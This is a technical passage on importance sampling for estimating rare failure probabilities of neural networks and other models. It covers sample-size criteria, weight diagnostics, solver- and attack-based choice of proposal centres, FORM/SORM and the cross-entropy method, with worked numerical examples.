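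Naive Monte Carlo meets the condition exactly, since every failure has $\ell = 1/p$. Then $e^D = 1/p$, or a million draws for a one-in-a-million failure. In the one-sided toy case, with the threshold and the centre of the proposal both at 4.75, $D$ is about 1.6 and $e^D$ about 5. These numbers give a scale for the sample size but don't guarantee any particular accuracy. For a 10% standard error, naive Monte Carlo needs $100/p$ draws, and the upper bound requires $10{,}000/p$ draws to guarantee a mean error of 10%.

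### The chi-square criterion

An older criterion averages the relative weight itself instead of its logarithm:

$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim q^*}\bigl[\ell(X)\bigr] = 1 + \chi^2.$$

Here the chi-square divergence compares $q^*$ with the whole proposal, not just with the proposal's failures, so it equals the relative variance. Sanz-Alonso and Wang review a bound that needs no concentration condition. If the tester rescales the weights to add up to 1, the mean squared error for any quantity between −1 and 1 is at most $4\rho/n$. They also prove that far fewer than $\rho$ draws give a large error for some such quantity, provided the relative weights of true failures have a variance smaller than the square of their mean.

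Since the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm, $\rho$ is never smaller than $e^D$, and it can be much larger. In one example, Chatterjee and Diaconis simulate 100 tosses of a fair coin and reweight them to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Their formulas give about 3,700 draws based on the divergence and 2.8 million based on the variance.

*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) derives both criteria from one argument. A set of $n$ weights is most uneven when one sample has all the weight. Its Kullback-Leibler divergence from equal weights is then $\log n$, and its chi-square divergence is $n - 1$. If the proposal is further from the target than this, $n$ samples cannot represent the difference, so importance sampling must misestimate some quantity, though not necessarily the one the tester wants. For failures, the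 chi-square version implies that, with probability at least one half, either $\hat p$ is too high or the estimate of $\rho$ is wrong. A tester who only wants $p$ can accept a wrong estimate of $\rho$.

Three versions of the example, all with the proposal $N(3,1)$, show how differently the two criteria behave:

| Failures at | $e^D$ | $\rho$ | Typical result of 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x \ge 3$ only | 3.5 | 4.4 | within about 2% |
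| $x \ge 3$ or $x \le -6$ | 3.5 | 6 million | within about 2% |
| $x \ge 3$ or $x \le -3.2$ | 2,200 | 820 million | 34% too low |

When the left-hand part is at −6, the divergence gives a sensible answer, because less than a millionth of $p$ lies there and the enormous log-weights therefore add little. When the left-hand part is at −3.2, the divergence gives a badly wrong answer, because a run of 2,200 draws almost never reaches that part.

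The theorem still holds in this case, but its condition does not. Right-hand failures have an average $\log \ell$ of 0.8 and never exceed 1.7. Left-hand failures average 21.1 and never fall below 20.3. Weighted by their shares of $p$, these averages combine to

$$D \approx 0.663 \times 0.85 + 0.337 \times 21.1 \approx 7.7,$$

a value that no failure comes near. The standard deviation of the log-weights is 9.6, larger than $D$. At 2,200 draws, the upper bound only limits the mean relative error to 216%, and the lower bound says nothing at all. The chi-square figure of 820 million is closer to what the example needs, but even then only about one run in five would contain a left-hand failure. The converse of Sanz-Alonso and Wang does not apply either, since the variance of the relative weights is about 92 times the square of their mean.

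### An exact condition for consistency

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, replace the average log-weight with the whole distribution of weights. They consider a sequence of problems in which the failure region, the dimension, the proposal and the number of draws may all change, for instance as failures become rarer. The estimator is consistent if $\hat p/p$ converges to 1 in probability along the sequence. They prove that this happens if and only if

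$$\frac{\ell(X)}{n} \to 0 \quad \text{in probability, for } X \sim q^*.$$

A draw at $x$ adds $\ell(x)/n$ to $\hat p/p$. The condition therefore requires that, for every fraction $\varepsilon$, the failures that would each add more than $\varepsilon p$ to the estimate if drawn make up a share of $p$ that shrinks to zero.

Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem leaves the outcome open when $\log n$ is within about one spread of $D$. This hardly matters if the log-weights lie close together. In the two-sided example, however, the open range covers every sample size a tester would consider, and the new condition determines the outcome there. The condition describes a limit, but the quantity inside it is also defined for a single problem. Setting $\varepsilon = 0.1$ means that no single draw may add more than a tenth of $p$ to the estimate. From about 55 draws up to 6.5 billion, the failures that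 satisfy this cap hold 66% of $p$, which is exactly the right-hand share. The left-hand part begins to count only beyond 6.5 billion draws. At 82 billion, the number that gives a 10% standard error, the share reaches 99%. Such a plateau explains why an estimate can look settled over eight orders of magnitude in the number of draws.

Counting the failures in a run does not show whether the condition holds. Beh and colleagues show that the expected number of failing draws must grow without limit, because otherwise some fixed fraction of runs would contain no failures and report zero. They also show that this growth is not enough. In the two-sided example, for instance, there were thousands of failures, but all of them were on the right.

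Their results are encouraging for a single failure region with a flat boundary, when the noise is Gaussian and the proposal is the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the true failures. As the failures become rarer, $D$ approaches $\tfrac12\log(2\pi/e) \approx 0.42$, so $e^D$ settles near 1.5, while naive Monte Carlo needs more than $1/p$ draws, a number that keeps growing. But a tester doesn't know this mean and covariance, and a mean in the wrong direction can raise $e^D$ sharply. Their formulas imply that in the one-sided toy case, turning a shift of length 4.75 away from the right direction multiplies $e^D$ by about 23 at 30 degrees and by nearly a thousand at 45 degrees. Beh and colleagues do not know whether the advantage over naive Monte Carlo extends to failure regions of other shapes.

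### Diagnostics computed from the weights

Testers cannot calculate the required sample size from these criteria, because $D$, $\rho$ and the distribution of $\ell$ under $q^*$ depend on failures that the run may not have found. They therefore compute diagnostics from the draws they have.

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the estimated standard error, the most obvious diagnostic, cannot work as a general test of convergence. A small estimated variance is necessary for convergence but not sufficient. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, there is a sample size that depends only on $\varepsilon$ by which the estimated variance drops below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - 4\varepsilon$, however poorly the proposal matches the target. The bound on that sample size is about $10^{303}$ for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so the theorem matters mainly in principle, but their coin example shows the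 problem at a practical sample size. With 100 draws, a typical run reaches no more than about 62 heads, a range that holds only 5% of the target distribution. The estimate is then far too low, even though the estimated standard deviation is small.

The effective sample size measures how evenly the weights are spread:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$, equals the number of samples $n$ when all weights are equal and 1 when a single weight dominates. Over all draws, it is roughly $n$ divided by the mean squared weight. For a failure probability, the sums should include only the failing draws. Sanz-Alonso suggests a variant for when the mean squared weight is infinite. It rescales the weights to $\hat w_i$, which sum to 1, and computes $\exp(-\sum_i \hat w_i \log \hat w_i)$, which depends less on the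 largest weights.

Chatterjee and Diaconis propose a simpler diagnostic, the largest weight's share of the total weight. They average this share over repeated runs and suggest treating the sample as large enough when the average falls below a threshold such as 0.01. They prove that the share must become small if the estimate converges, and give a heuristic argument for the reverse when the log-weights concentrate. In their counterexample, the proposal chooses uniformly among $N$ points, while the target puts slightly more than half of its probability on the last point and spreads the rest evenly. With a million points and a thousand draws, 99.9% of runs miss the last point. All the observed weights are then equal and the largest share is 0.1%, but the estimated total is about half its true value.

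The third diagnostic estimates the shape of the weights' upper tail. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the $M = \min(S/5,\, 3\sqrt S)$ largest of $S$ weights, which is 300 out of 10,000. When the distribution's shape parameter $k$ is positive, the chance of a weight above $w$ falls off like $w^{-1/k}$, so a larger $k$ means a heavier tail. The weights have finite variance when $k$ is below 0.5. Vehtari and colleagues found that estimates remain usable up to a fitted value $\hat k$ of about 0.7 if the user also smooths the largest weights, and they recommend a warning above that.

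This diagnostic can detect when a Gaussian proposal is so narrow that the variance is infinite, which the sample variance cannot show. In one dimension, with a standard deviation $s$ smaller than the nominal 1, the tail of the weights has $k = 1 - s^2$, which reaches 0.5 exactly where the variance becomes infinite. The diagnostic can also be too strict. The best-fitting Gaussian that Beh and colleagues analyse is very narrow in the direction of failure. In the one-sided toy case it has $k \approx 0.96$ and infinite variance, but a typical run of 10,000 draws should still come within about 2% of $p$. Beh and colleagues conjecture that such heavy tails become a disadvantage as the number of draws grows, and that naive Monte Carlo may converge faster once it has enough draws to converge at all.

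### What they report in the example

In a typical run of 10,000 draws from $N(3,1)$, every diagnostic applied to the failing draws looks healthy, while a third of $p$ is missing:

| Diagnostic | Warning level | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | below 10% of failures, the training target of Yang and colleagues | 46% of failures |
| Share of the largest weight | above 1% | 0.08% |
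| Pareto $\hat k$ | above 0.7 | negative |

The fitted $\hat k$ is negative because the observed weights cannot exceed 0.011, the weight at $x = 3$. If the tester could include the left-hand failures in their proper proportion, the effective sample size would fall from 46% of the failures to about $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$%. Sanz-Alonso's variant gives 57% and also misses the left-hand failures.

Including the harmless draws doesn't solve the problem. Over all 10,000 draws, the effective sample size is typically a few dozen and the largest weight is more than a tenth of the total, so these diagnostics do give a warning. They would give the same warning if the network failed only on the right and the estimate were accurate, because the weights depend on the nominal distribution and the proposal but not on the network. The average weight has the same defect. It should be 1, and in this run it would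 be about 0.8, a sign that the draws have not covered a fifth of the nominal distribution. In the one-sided case with the threshold at 4.75, it would be only about 0.2, even though the estimate is excellent. Vehtari and colleagues suggest fitting $k$ to weights adjusted for the quantity of interest, but when that quantity can be zero, their adjustment multiplies a failure's weight by only $\sqrt 2$ relative to a non-failure's. To assess the failures, a tester has to fit $k$ to their weights separately.

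The chi-square divergence computed from a batch has the same limitation. The toy example of Yang and colleagues showed that it is least reliable where coverage is worst. In that example, the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, which averages over failures drawn from the proposal instead of from the true failure distribution, was close to its true value in most batches. This stability makes it a better training signal, but it is not a test of coverage, because regions the proposal seldom samples contribute little to the average. In the two-sided example, the left-hand part raises it by only 0.41. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the effective sample size can stay high while unseen failures make the true chi-square divergence arbitrarily large.

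Diagnostics do work when the draws extend towards the missed failures. For example, the earlier proposal $N(8,1)$ overshot the failures at $x \ge 3$. In 1,000 draws, the few closest to 3 have much larger weights than the rest. The largest weight is typically about 80% of the total, the effective sample size is between 1 and 2, and $\hat k$ is well above 1. The diagnostics detect this problem because the weights of the observed draws rise steadily towards the part of the region that the run missed. In the other example, harmless inputs separate the two sides, and no trend among the right-hand failures indicates that there are more failures beyond those inputs.

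### Confidence intervals

An interval adds no information about unseen regions. In the two-sided example, the nominal 95% interval from 10,000 weighted draws almost never contains $p$.

Confidence intervals for rare events need care even with naive Monte Carlo. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (Bai and Lam, 2023) compares several ways to construct them. The textbook interval relies on the normal approximation, whose error the paper bounds by roughly $0.47/\sqrt{np}$. This bound is small only when the expected number of failures, $np$, is large. Bai and Lam point out that using an observed count of, say, 30 failures to justify the approximation is circular, because inferring that $np$ is about 30 already assumes that the count is close to its mean.

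Bai and Lam find that the normal interval and Wilson's interval, a standard refinement of it, can both cover the true value less often than their nominal level. The exact interval, computed directly from the binomial distribution, never does, but it is somewhat too wide. In the two-sided example, 1,000 naive draws produce two failures on average, and the nominal 95% intervals contain $p$ in 87% of runs for the normal interval, 94% for Wilson's and 98% for the exact one. Most of the normal interval's misses occur in runs without any failures, where it shrinks to the single point zero. Bai and Lam also consider sampling until a fixed number of failures has appeared, and provide an exact interval for that case.

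The exact binomial interval requires each draw to count as 0 or 1, so it works for naive draws but not for weighted ones. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) measured how often intervals contained the truth for two types of rare-event estimator. The tighter intervals did so 87% to 89% of the time for estimators designed to be accurate with high probability but without a guarantee on their variance, and 93% to 95% of the time for estimators with a variance guarantee. Making the intervals 50% wider raised coverage for the estimators without the guarantee to about 98% or more. That much widening can compensate for neglecting a small part of the failure region, but the interval would have to be about 14 times as wide to cover the missing third in the example.

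### Checks that can reveal an unvisited region

Repeating the run with new random numbers and the same proposal is nearly useless here, because a hundred runs from $N(3,1)$ would all give 0.00135 to within a few per cent. A restart helps only if it also repeats the search that placed the proposal. Some searches would then settle at 3 and lead to an estimate of 0.00135, while others would settle at −3.2 and lead to about 0.00069. Each estimate would have a standard error of about 2%, so the difference would be too large to be sampling noise.

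Agreement between restarts is weaker evidence. If a search is equally likely to end on either side, five searches all end on the same side 6% of the time. If four in five end on the right, this happens a third of the time. Chains of samples can mislead in the same way. Dorman and colleagues' sampler explores a language model's outputs by repeatedly rewriting part of an existing text. Yang and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 Small, using target tokens with known probabilities. For each of three tokens with probabilities between $1.4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $1.8 \times 10^{-6}$, the sampler examined 128,000 texts and never found the token. Yang and colleagues warn that such chains can still pass the Gelman-Rubin test. The test compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, so it doesn't detect a region that all the chains have missed.

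It is therefore better to search for failures separately from estimating their probability, using different starting points and methods, and to compute the weight $w(x)$ of every failure found, which doesn't require drawing it from the proposal. In the example, a failure at −3.2 has a weight of 1.33 million, compared with at most 0.011 for the failures in the run, so finding one is enough to reveal the problem. The tester can also lower the failure threshold until naive Monte Carlo needs few enough samples to be practical. With the edges moved in to 2 and −2.2, a thousand naive draws find about 37 failures, about 14 of them on the left. This works only if the hidden region still exists at the easier threshold and is large enough to notice.

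The number of searches limits what their failure to find a region can show. Ten searches will almost certainly find a region that half of all searches reach, but a hundred independent searches will miss a region that only 1% reach 37% of the time, and finding it with 95% probability takes about 300. A network with many wrong classes and thousands of input directions may have many such regions, and a region's probability need not be related to how easily a search finds it. To rule out a missed region, the tester needs a guarantee that covers unsampled inputs, such as a verified enclosure of the failure region or a certified upper bound on $p$.

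## Sampling around the most likely failure points

The estimate in the two-sided example went wrong because the failure region had two parts and the proposal had only one centre. Adding a second centre at −3.2 fixes it. For a real network, the tester also has to find out how many centres are enough and where to put them. When the noise is Gaussian, a geometric condition determines both.

### How the tangent plane limits the weights

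Put the unperturbed input at the origin and measure the noise in standard deviations, so that the nominal distribution is $N(0, I)$. Its density falls with distance from the origin, so the most likely failure point $a$ is the failing input nearest to the origin. If the proposal is $N(a, I)$, the same noise centred at $a$, the weight is

$$w(x) = \exp\left(\tfrac12\|a\|^2 - a\cdot x\right).$$

The weight depends only on how far $x$ lies in the direction of $a$. The plane through $a$ perpendicular to the line from the origin to $a$ divides the space in two. Every point on the far side satisfies $a\cdot x \ge \|a\|^2$, so its weight is at most $e^{-\|a\|^2/2}$. If the whole failure region lies on the far side, which is the half-space condition, no failure has a larger weight than the most likely failure point.

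This also limits the variance. The mean squared contribution is at most the largest weight times $p$, so the relative variance is at most $e^{-\|a\|^2/2}/p - 1$. In the one-sided toy case with a threshold of 4.75, this bound is about 11 and the actual relative variance is 5.4. The bound is less useful for a narrow failure region, where $p$ is much smaller and few draws from the proposal fail.

A convex failure region always meets the condition. If it contained a point on the near side of the plane, it would also contain the straight line from that point to $a$, and part of that line would be closer to the origin than $a$. A region that bends around the origin can violate the condition even if it is in one piece. On the near side, the weight grows exponentially with distance from the plane, which is why a failure at −3.2 had a weight of 1.33 million.

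The remedy is to divide the failure region into parts that each meet the condition with a centre of their own. With centres $a_1, \dots, a_r$, the proposal is an equal mixture:

$$q(x) = \frac1r\sum_{i=1}^{r} N(x;\, a_i, I).$$

Since $q$ is at least $1/r$ times each component, a failure beyond the tangent plane at $a_i$ has a weight of at most $r\,e^{-\|a_i\|^2/2}$.

For the two-sided example, the mixture is half $N(3,1)$ and half $N(-3.2,1)$. The largest weight is now 0.022 on the right and 0.012 on the left. Each half of the mixture receives half of the draws, which doubles the mean squared contribution that its own part would otherwise have, so the relative variance is

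$$\frac{2\,(8.0\times10^{-6} + 2.2\times10^{-6})}{0.002037^2} - 1 \approx 3.9.$$

Reaching a 10% error now takes about 390 draws, compared with 49,000 for naive Monte Carlo and 82 billion for sampling around a single centre. After 10,000 draws the standard error is 2.0%. The standard error calculated from the single-centre samples was almost the same, 1.8%, even though that estimate was 34% too low.

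### Finding every centre with a solver

The 2020 paper by Bai and colleagues that gave the earlier bound on the number of draws also gives an algorithm that finds a complete set of centres for a network built from ReLUs. A ReLU is a unit that outputs its input when that input is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into finitely many regions and its output is a linear function of the input within each one.

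The algorithm first writes the network as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A ReLU with input $v$ and output $y$ needs one extra variable $b$, which is 0 or 1. If $v$ always lies between a lower bound $l < 0$ and an upper bound $u > 0$, four linear constraints describe the unit exactly:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge v, \qquad y \le u\,b, \qquad y \le v - l\,(1-b).$$

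When $b = 1$, the constraints force $y = v$, and when $b = 0$, they force $y = 0$. Fully connected, convolutional and average-pooling layers are already linear, but max pooling needs the same kind of binary variables. The softmax at the end of a classifier can be dropped because it doesn't change which class has the highest score.

The solver then minimises the distance from the origin, subject to the constraints that describe the network and to the requirement that the input is a failure. In general notation, with noise $N(\mu, \Sigma)$ and a network that fails when $g(x) \ge \gamma$, it solves

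$$\min_x\ (x-\mu)^T\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x) \ge \gamma.$$

The solution is the first centre $a_1$. The tester adds the constraint $(a_1-\mu)^T\Sigma^{-1}(x-a_1) < 0$, which removes everything beyond the tangent plane at $a_1$, and solves again. If failures remain, the nearest one is the second centre, and the tester removes its half-space in the same way. The tester repeats this until the solver proves that no failures remain. The tester then samples from an equally weighted mixture of distributions placed at the centres and averages the weighted failure indicators over all samples.

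In the two-sided example, the first search returns 3 and removes everything to the right of it. The second returns −3.2 and removes everything to the left. The third finds no failures between the two, and the algorithm stops.

That last search proves that every failure lies beyond at least one of the tangent planes, so no failure can have a weight above the cap. No diagnostic could guarantee this for unsampled inputs. The searches must end because each one eliminates at least one linear piece of the failure region, so the number of pieces limits the number of centres. Without finitely many linear pieces, the algorithm might never finish. For example, if a system failed everywhere outside a circle, every point on the circle would be equally near, and any finite set of tangent planes would leave some failures uncovered.

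### What the guarantee covers

Bai and colleagues prove that the mean squared contribution divided by $p^2$ grows at most polynomially as the threshold $\gamma$ rises, while $p$ itself shrinks exponentially. This makes the estimator asymptotically optimal, which means that

$$\lim_{\gamma\to\infty}\frac{\log \mathbb{E}_q[Z^2]}{\log \mathbb{E}_q[Z]} = 2,$$

where $Z$ is the contribution of one draw. The mean square can never be smaller than the squared mean, so this is the best exponential rate possible. The reason is the cap on the weights. No failure weighs more than $r\,e^{-\|a_1\|^2/2}$, and $p$ shrinks at the same exponential rate, because nearly all of it comes from the surroundings of the nearest failure point.

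The relative variance can grow very slowly as failures become rarer. For a flat boundary, it rises roughly in proportion to the distance to the boundary. Moving the toy threshold from 4.75 to 9.5 lowers $p$ from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-21}$ but only doubles the relative variance, from 5.4 to about 11.

The theorem about rising thresholds assumes Gaussian inputs, a piecewise linear model with finitely many pieces, and a failure probability above zero at every threshold. A ReLU network can meet the last condition, but a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, cannot because its output has a maximum. Bai and colleagues also apply their method to forests, where the cap on the weights still holds but the theorem does not strictly apply.

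The method extends to mixtures of Gaussians by repeating the search for each component. Uniform noise on a box is harder because all inputs in the box are equally likely, so no failure point is the most likely. Engineers usually convert such noise to Gaussian variables by a change of coordinates. But this change is nonlinear, so the network is no longer piecewise linear in the new coordinates and the solver's encoding no longer applies.

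Polynomial growth can also include a large constant factor, which can come from the number of centres. In the earlier example, a network fails when the noise reaches 4.75 in any of ten perpendicular directions, and sampling around one centre covered only a tenth of $p$. Ten equal centres give a relative variance of 5.4, the same as for a single direction, because each receives a tenth of the draws and covers a tenth of $p$. But if nearly all of $p$ belonged to one of the ten, nine draws in ten would be wasted. Bai and colleagues mention that tuning each centre's share of the draws could help, but they keep the shares equal. In the two-sided example, the best split sends 66% of the draws to the right and lowers the relative variance only from 3.9 to 3.5.

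### Results on small networks

The first experiments of Bai and colleagues use models with two inputs, trained on a grid of 2,601 points labelled by a known formula. The failure region is roughly convex and needs one centre. They compare their proposal with uniform sampling over a square that contains nearly all of the failure probability, using 50,000 draws per estimate. Both methods gave similar estimates, but their relative errors per draw diverged as less noise made failures rarer:

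| Model | Centred proposal | Uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 2.5 to 5 | 5 to 40 |
| ReLU network, two hidden layers of 100 | 2.5 to 10 | 5 to 55 |

The number of draws needed is proportional to the square of this error, so at the rarest setting uniform sampling would need about 64 times as many draws for the forest and 30 times as many for the network. Uniform sampling is a weak baseline, and it gets worse as the number of inputs grows.

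A second problem has two separate failure regions, and the algorithm found a centre in each. The error ratio between uniform sampling and the mixture rose from 2 to between 5 and 6. For the network, the centres are about 4.2 and 5.5 units from the origin. Even with a standard deviation of 1, noise is roughly a thousand times less likely to extend 5.5 units towards the second centre than 4.2 units towards the first. The second region therefore holds very little of $p$. Leaving it out would hardly have changed the estimate, so this was a mild test of the need for several centres.

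The realistic test uses the MAGIC Gamma Telescope data, which contains 19,020 records of particle showers with ten features each. The task is to distinguish showers caused by gamma rays from those caused by cosmic rays. Bai and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, which reached 87% accuracy, and a forest of ten trees. They then added Gaussian noise to one test record that both models classified correctly. Sampling required 217 centres for the network and 53 for the forest. Even with only ten inputs and 40 hidden neurons, the network's failure region was far from convex.

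With 50,000 draws, about 230 per centre, they obtained narrow confidence intervals at every noise level and concluded that the estimates were very accurate. The solver had ruled out any failure beyond the reach of the 217 centres, which is stronger evidence of accuracy than the intervals. They did not compare the estimates with naive Monte Carlo or another independent method.

Finding the first centre took between 0.2 and 0.44 seconds for toy networks with 150 to 200 neurons, and the time did not rise clearly with size. The number of variables and constraints grows only linearly with the number of neurons, but the problem is NP-hard. In the worst case, the solver has to consider every combination of active and inactive ReLUs, and a large image classifier can have millions of ReLUs. The final search, which must prove that no failures remain, is a formal verification problem. The method therefore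 has the same scaling limits as formal verifiers, and it may need hundreds of searches before it reaches that final one.

### Estimates from the nearest point alone

Structural engineers have long used the most likely failure point without sampling around it. The first-order reliability method, FORM, pretends that the failure boundary is flat and coincides with the tangent plane. If the nearest failure is $\beta$ standard deviations away, the estimate is

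$$p_{\text{FORM}} = \Phi(-\beta),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The second-order method, SORM, corrects for curvature. In its simplest form it multiplies the FORM estimate by a factor for each direction along the boundary:

$$p_{\text{SORM}} = \Phi(-\beta)\prod_{i}\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\beta\kappa_i}}.$$

Here $\kappa_i$ is the curvature in direction $i$, positive where the boundary bends away from the origin.

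Curvature matters more with many inputs, because the small corrections for each direction multiply together. Suppose the nearest point on the boundary is 4.75 standard deviations away, and the boundary bends so gently that its radius of curvature is 1,000 standard deviations. With 784 pixels, it bends in 783 directions. The true probability is about $1.4\times10^{-7}$, while FORM gives $1.0\times10^{-6}$ and SORM gives $1.6\times10^{-7}$. Importance sampling centred on the nearest point does not require calculating the curvature and reaches a 10% error in about 670 draws.

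FORM and SORM also depend on having found every part of the failure region. In the two-sided example, FORM at the nearest point gives $\Phi(-3) = 0.00135$, the same wrong answer as the single-centred proposal.

### Using an adversarial attack to find the centre

When a network is too large for a solver, the tester can use gradients to search for the nearest failure point, and attackers have already developed tools for this. Furon's lecture slides *Security of AI/ML* (2024) define the best possible untargeted attack as the misclassified input closest to the original. If distance is Euclidean and the noise is Gaussian with the same strength in every direction, this input is also the most likely failure point.

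Engineers' and attackers' searches also resemble each other. HL-RF, a standard search in reliability engineering, replaces the failure function $s$ with its linear approximation at the current point $x_k$ and jumps to the nearest point where that approximation is zero:

$$x_{k+1} = \frac{\nabla s(x_k)\cdot x_k - s(x_k)}{\|\nabla s(x_k)\|^2}\,\nabla s(x_k).$$

Furon describes the Boundary Projection attack, whose second stage borrows from HL-RF. The attack first takes increasingly large steps until the classifier makes a mistake. It then moves along the boundary, reducing the distance while the input is misclassified and pushing the input back across the boundary when it is not. About 50 iterations are enough, and Furon estimates that a gradient takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so a search takes little compute compared with even a short sampling run.

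*Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) uses attacks in this way to guide the proposal towards inputs on which the network is vulnerable. Thales' open-source package *Statistical Reliability ML* (2024) likewise searches for the most likely failure point, using Newton's method or an attack from the Foolbox library, and then passes the result to FORM or an importance sampler. One search can thus give both a quick approximation and a sampling estimate that corrects it.

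Tit and Furon compared their method with FORM, SORM and the cross-entropy method, which learns a proposal from samples. They report accurate estimates for a variety of models on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also acknowledge that their method depends on the quality of the attack and cannot handle inputs as large as ImageNet photographs, which classifiers usually process as 150,528 numbers each. In his doctoral thesis, *Reliability of Deep Learning with rare event simulation* (2024), Tit also stresses that classical reliability methods are hard to apply to such high-dimensional data.

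### When the attack misses the nearest point

An attack can end on the failure boundary without finding its nearest point. The toy case with a flat boundary at 4.75 makes the cost easy to calculate. If the attack lands a distance $h$ to the side of the nearest point, the mean squared contribution is multiplied by $e^{h^2}$:

| Extra distance of the attack's point from the origin | Sideways error $h$ | Relative variance |
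|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5.4 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 63 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 730 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 130,000 |
| 25% | 3.6 | 2.1 million |

Naive Monte Carlo has a relative variance of about a million here, and a proposal centred on an attack's point that is 25% too far away has an even higher one. A perturbation 10% larger than necessary is a good result for an attacker, but centring the proposal on it requires over a hundred times as many draws. The increase comes from the wrong direction rather than the extra distance, since moving the centre 10% too far along the right direction increases the number of draws by only about 8%.

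Small errors in each pixel also add up. If every pixel of the centre is off by a hundredth of a standard deviation, and the combined error is entirely sideways, the toy case needs about 10% more draws for images the size of MNIST's, 43% more for CIFAR-10's, and about 4.1 million times as many for ImageNet's. This may be one reason attack-guided sampling fails on inputs of that size.

The attack also has to measure distance in a way that suits the noise. Many attacks limit the largest change to any pixel, so they change every pixel by the same amount and use only the sign of the gradient. If the boundary is flat and the gradient's entries are distributed like Gaussian noise, this direction is 37 degrees away from the direction of the nearest boundary point. It meets the boundary 25% farther out than that point, which is enough to lose the whole advantage over naive Monte Carlo.

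*How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (Rossolini, 2026) measures how well attacks represent failures under random noise. For each attack, successful or not, Rossolini took Gaussian noise, shifted it by $\kappa$ standard deviations in the attack's direction, rescaled the result to the size of the attack, and counted the misclassifications. With $\kappa = 0$ the direction is random, and with a very large $\kappa$ the noise reproduces the attack. Apart from the rescaling, this is the kind of proposal distribution an attack-guided sampler would use.

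An attack that succeeds more often can be a worse guide for sampling. Rossolini tested four classifiers on 2,000 ImageNet images, with 256 noise draws for each image and setting. On the ResNet-50 classifier, PGD, a standard attack that takes 20 gradient steps, succeeded on essentially every image. Yet noise shifted about 19 standard deviations in its direction caused errors only 1.5% to 6.9% of the time, depending on the size and type of perturbation. FGSM, an older attack that takes a single step, succeeded on only 80% to 93% of images, but noise shifted in its direction caused errors 9.4% to 20% of the time. An attack he designed to find broad failure regions, by averaging gradients over noisy inputs, raised this to between 10.6% and 26.6%.

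Rossolini chose the shift of 19 because it is small compared with the total length of the noise, but random noise has only about a $10^{-80}$ probability of moving 19 standard deviations in a given direction. For a failure probability of one in a million, the relevant shift is nearer 5. At that shift, error rates were high mostly for images that the classifier had labelled with low confidence, and confident predictions almost never changed. For most confidently classified images, failures in the attack's direction are therefore probably far rarer than one in a million, and any more common failures lie in other directions.

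These results do not test Tit and Furon's method directly. Rossolini studied attacks that cause the largest error within a fixed perturbation size. He left out the Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool attacks, which look for small perturbations and so should come closer to the most likely failure point. His results still show that a high success rate is not evidence that an attack has found that point.

### When the attack finds only one of several points

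An attack normally stops after finding one failing input, so the tester has only one centre to sample around, as in the original two-sided example. A sideways error in the centre's position usually shows up in the weights, because the draws spread across the boundary and their weights differ widely, but a missed failure region may not show up there.

With the half-space condition, the tester can build up a set of centres with little computation and no solver. The tester can run separate attacks towards each wrong class, from several random starting points, and check every failure $x$ they find against the existing centres. If $a_i\cdot(x - a_i) \ge 0$ for some centre $a_i$, the failure lies beyond that centre's tangent plane and its weight is within the cap. Otherwise the tester reduces the failure's distance from the origin as far as possible and adds the result as a new centre. The tester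 can check failures from any other source, such as naive draws with stronger noise, in the same way.

Including too many centres is safer than including too few. Adding eight useless centres to the repaired two-sided example raises the relative variance from 3.9 to at most about 24, so reaching a 10% error takes at most about 2,400 draws instead of 390. If the centre at −3.2 is left out, the estimate misses a third of the failure probability.

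## Learning where failures lie from samples

A solver needs the network's weights to find the most likely failure points, and an attack usually needs its gradients. Someone testing a driving simulator or a complete robot may have neither, but can still choose an input, run the system and measure the margin $s(x)$. Several methods build a proposal using only these runs. These methods work on almost any system, but the proposal covers only the failures that the runs indicate.

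### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method searches a family of distributions, such as all Gaussians, for the member closest to the ideal proposal $q^*$. It measures closeness by the divergence $D$, so the best member is the one that maximises $\mathbb{E}_{q^*}[\log q(X)]$. At the start there are no failures from which to estimate this average, so the method works towards the failure region in rounds. Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, describe the general approach. A typical version has four steps:

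1. Draw a batch of inputs, say 1,000, from the current proposal $q_t$. In the first round this is the nominal distribution.
2. Keep the 10% with the highest margins. The lowest margin among them becomes the threshold $b_t$. If more than 10% of the draws already fail, set the threshold to 0.
3. Refit the proposal to the kept draws by choosing the $q$ that maximises
$$\sum_{i:\ s(x_i)\ge b_t} \frac{f(x_i)}{q_t(x_i)}\,\log q(x_i).$$
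4. Repeat until the threshold reaches 0, then estimate $p$ with importance sampling from the latest proposal.

For a Gaussian, step 3 sets the new mean and covariance to the weighted mean and covariance of the kept draws. An improved version gives every draw a smooth weight $\Phi(s(x)/\sigma)$ instead of discarding 90% of them, and shrinks $\sigma$ each round.

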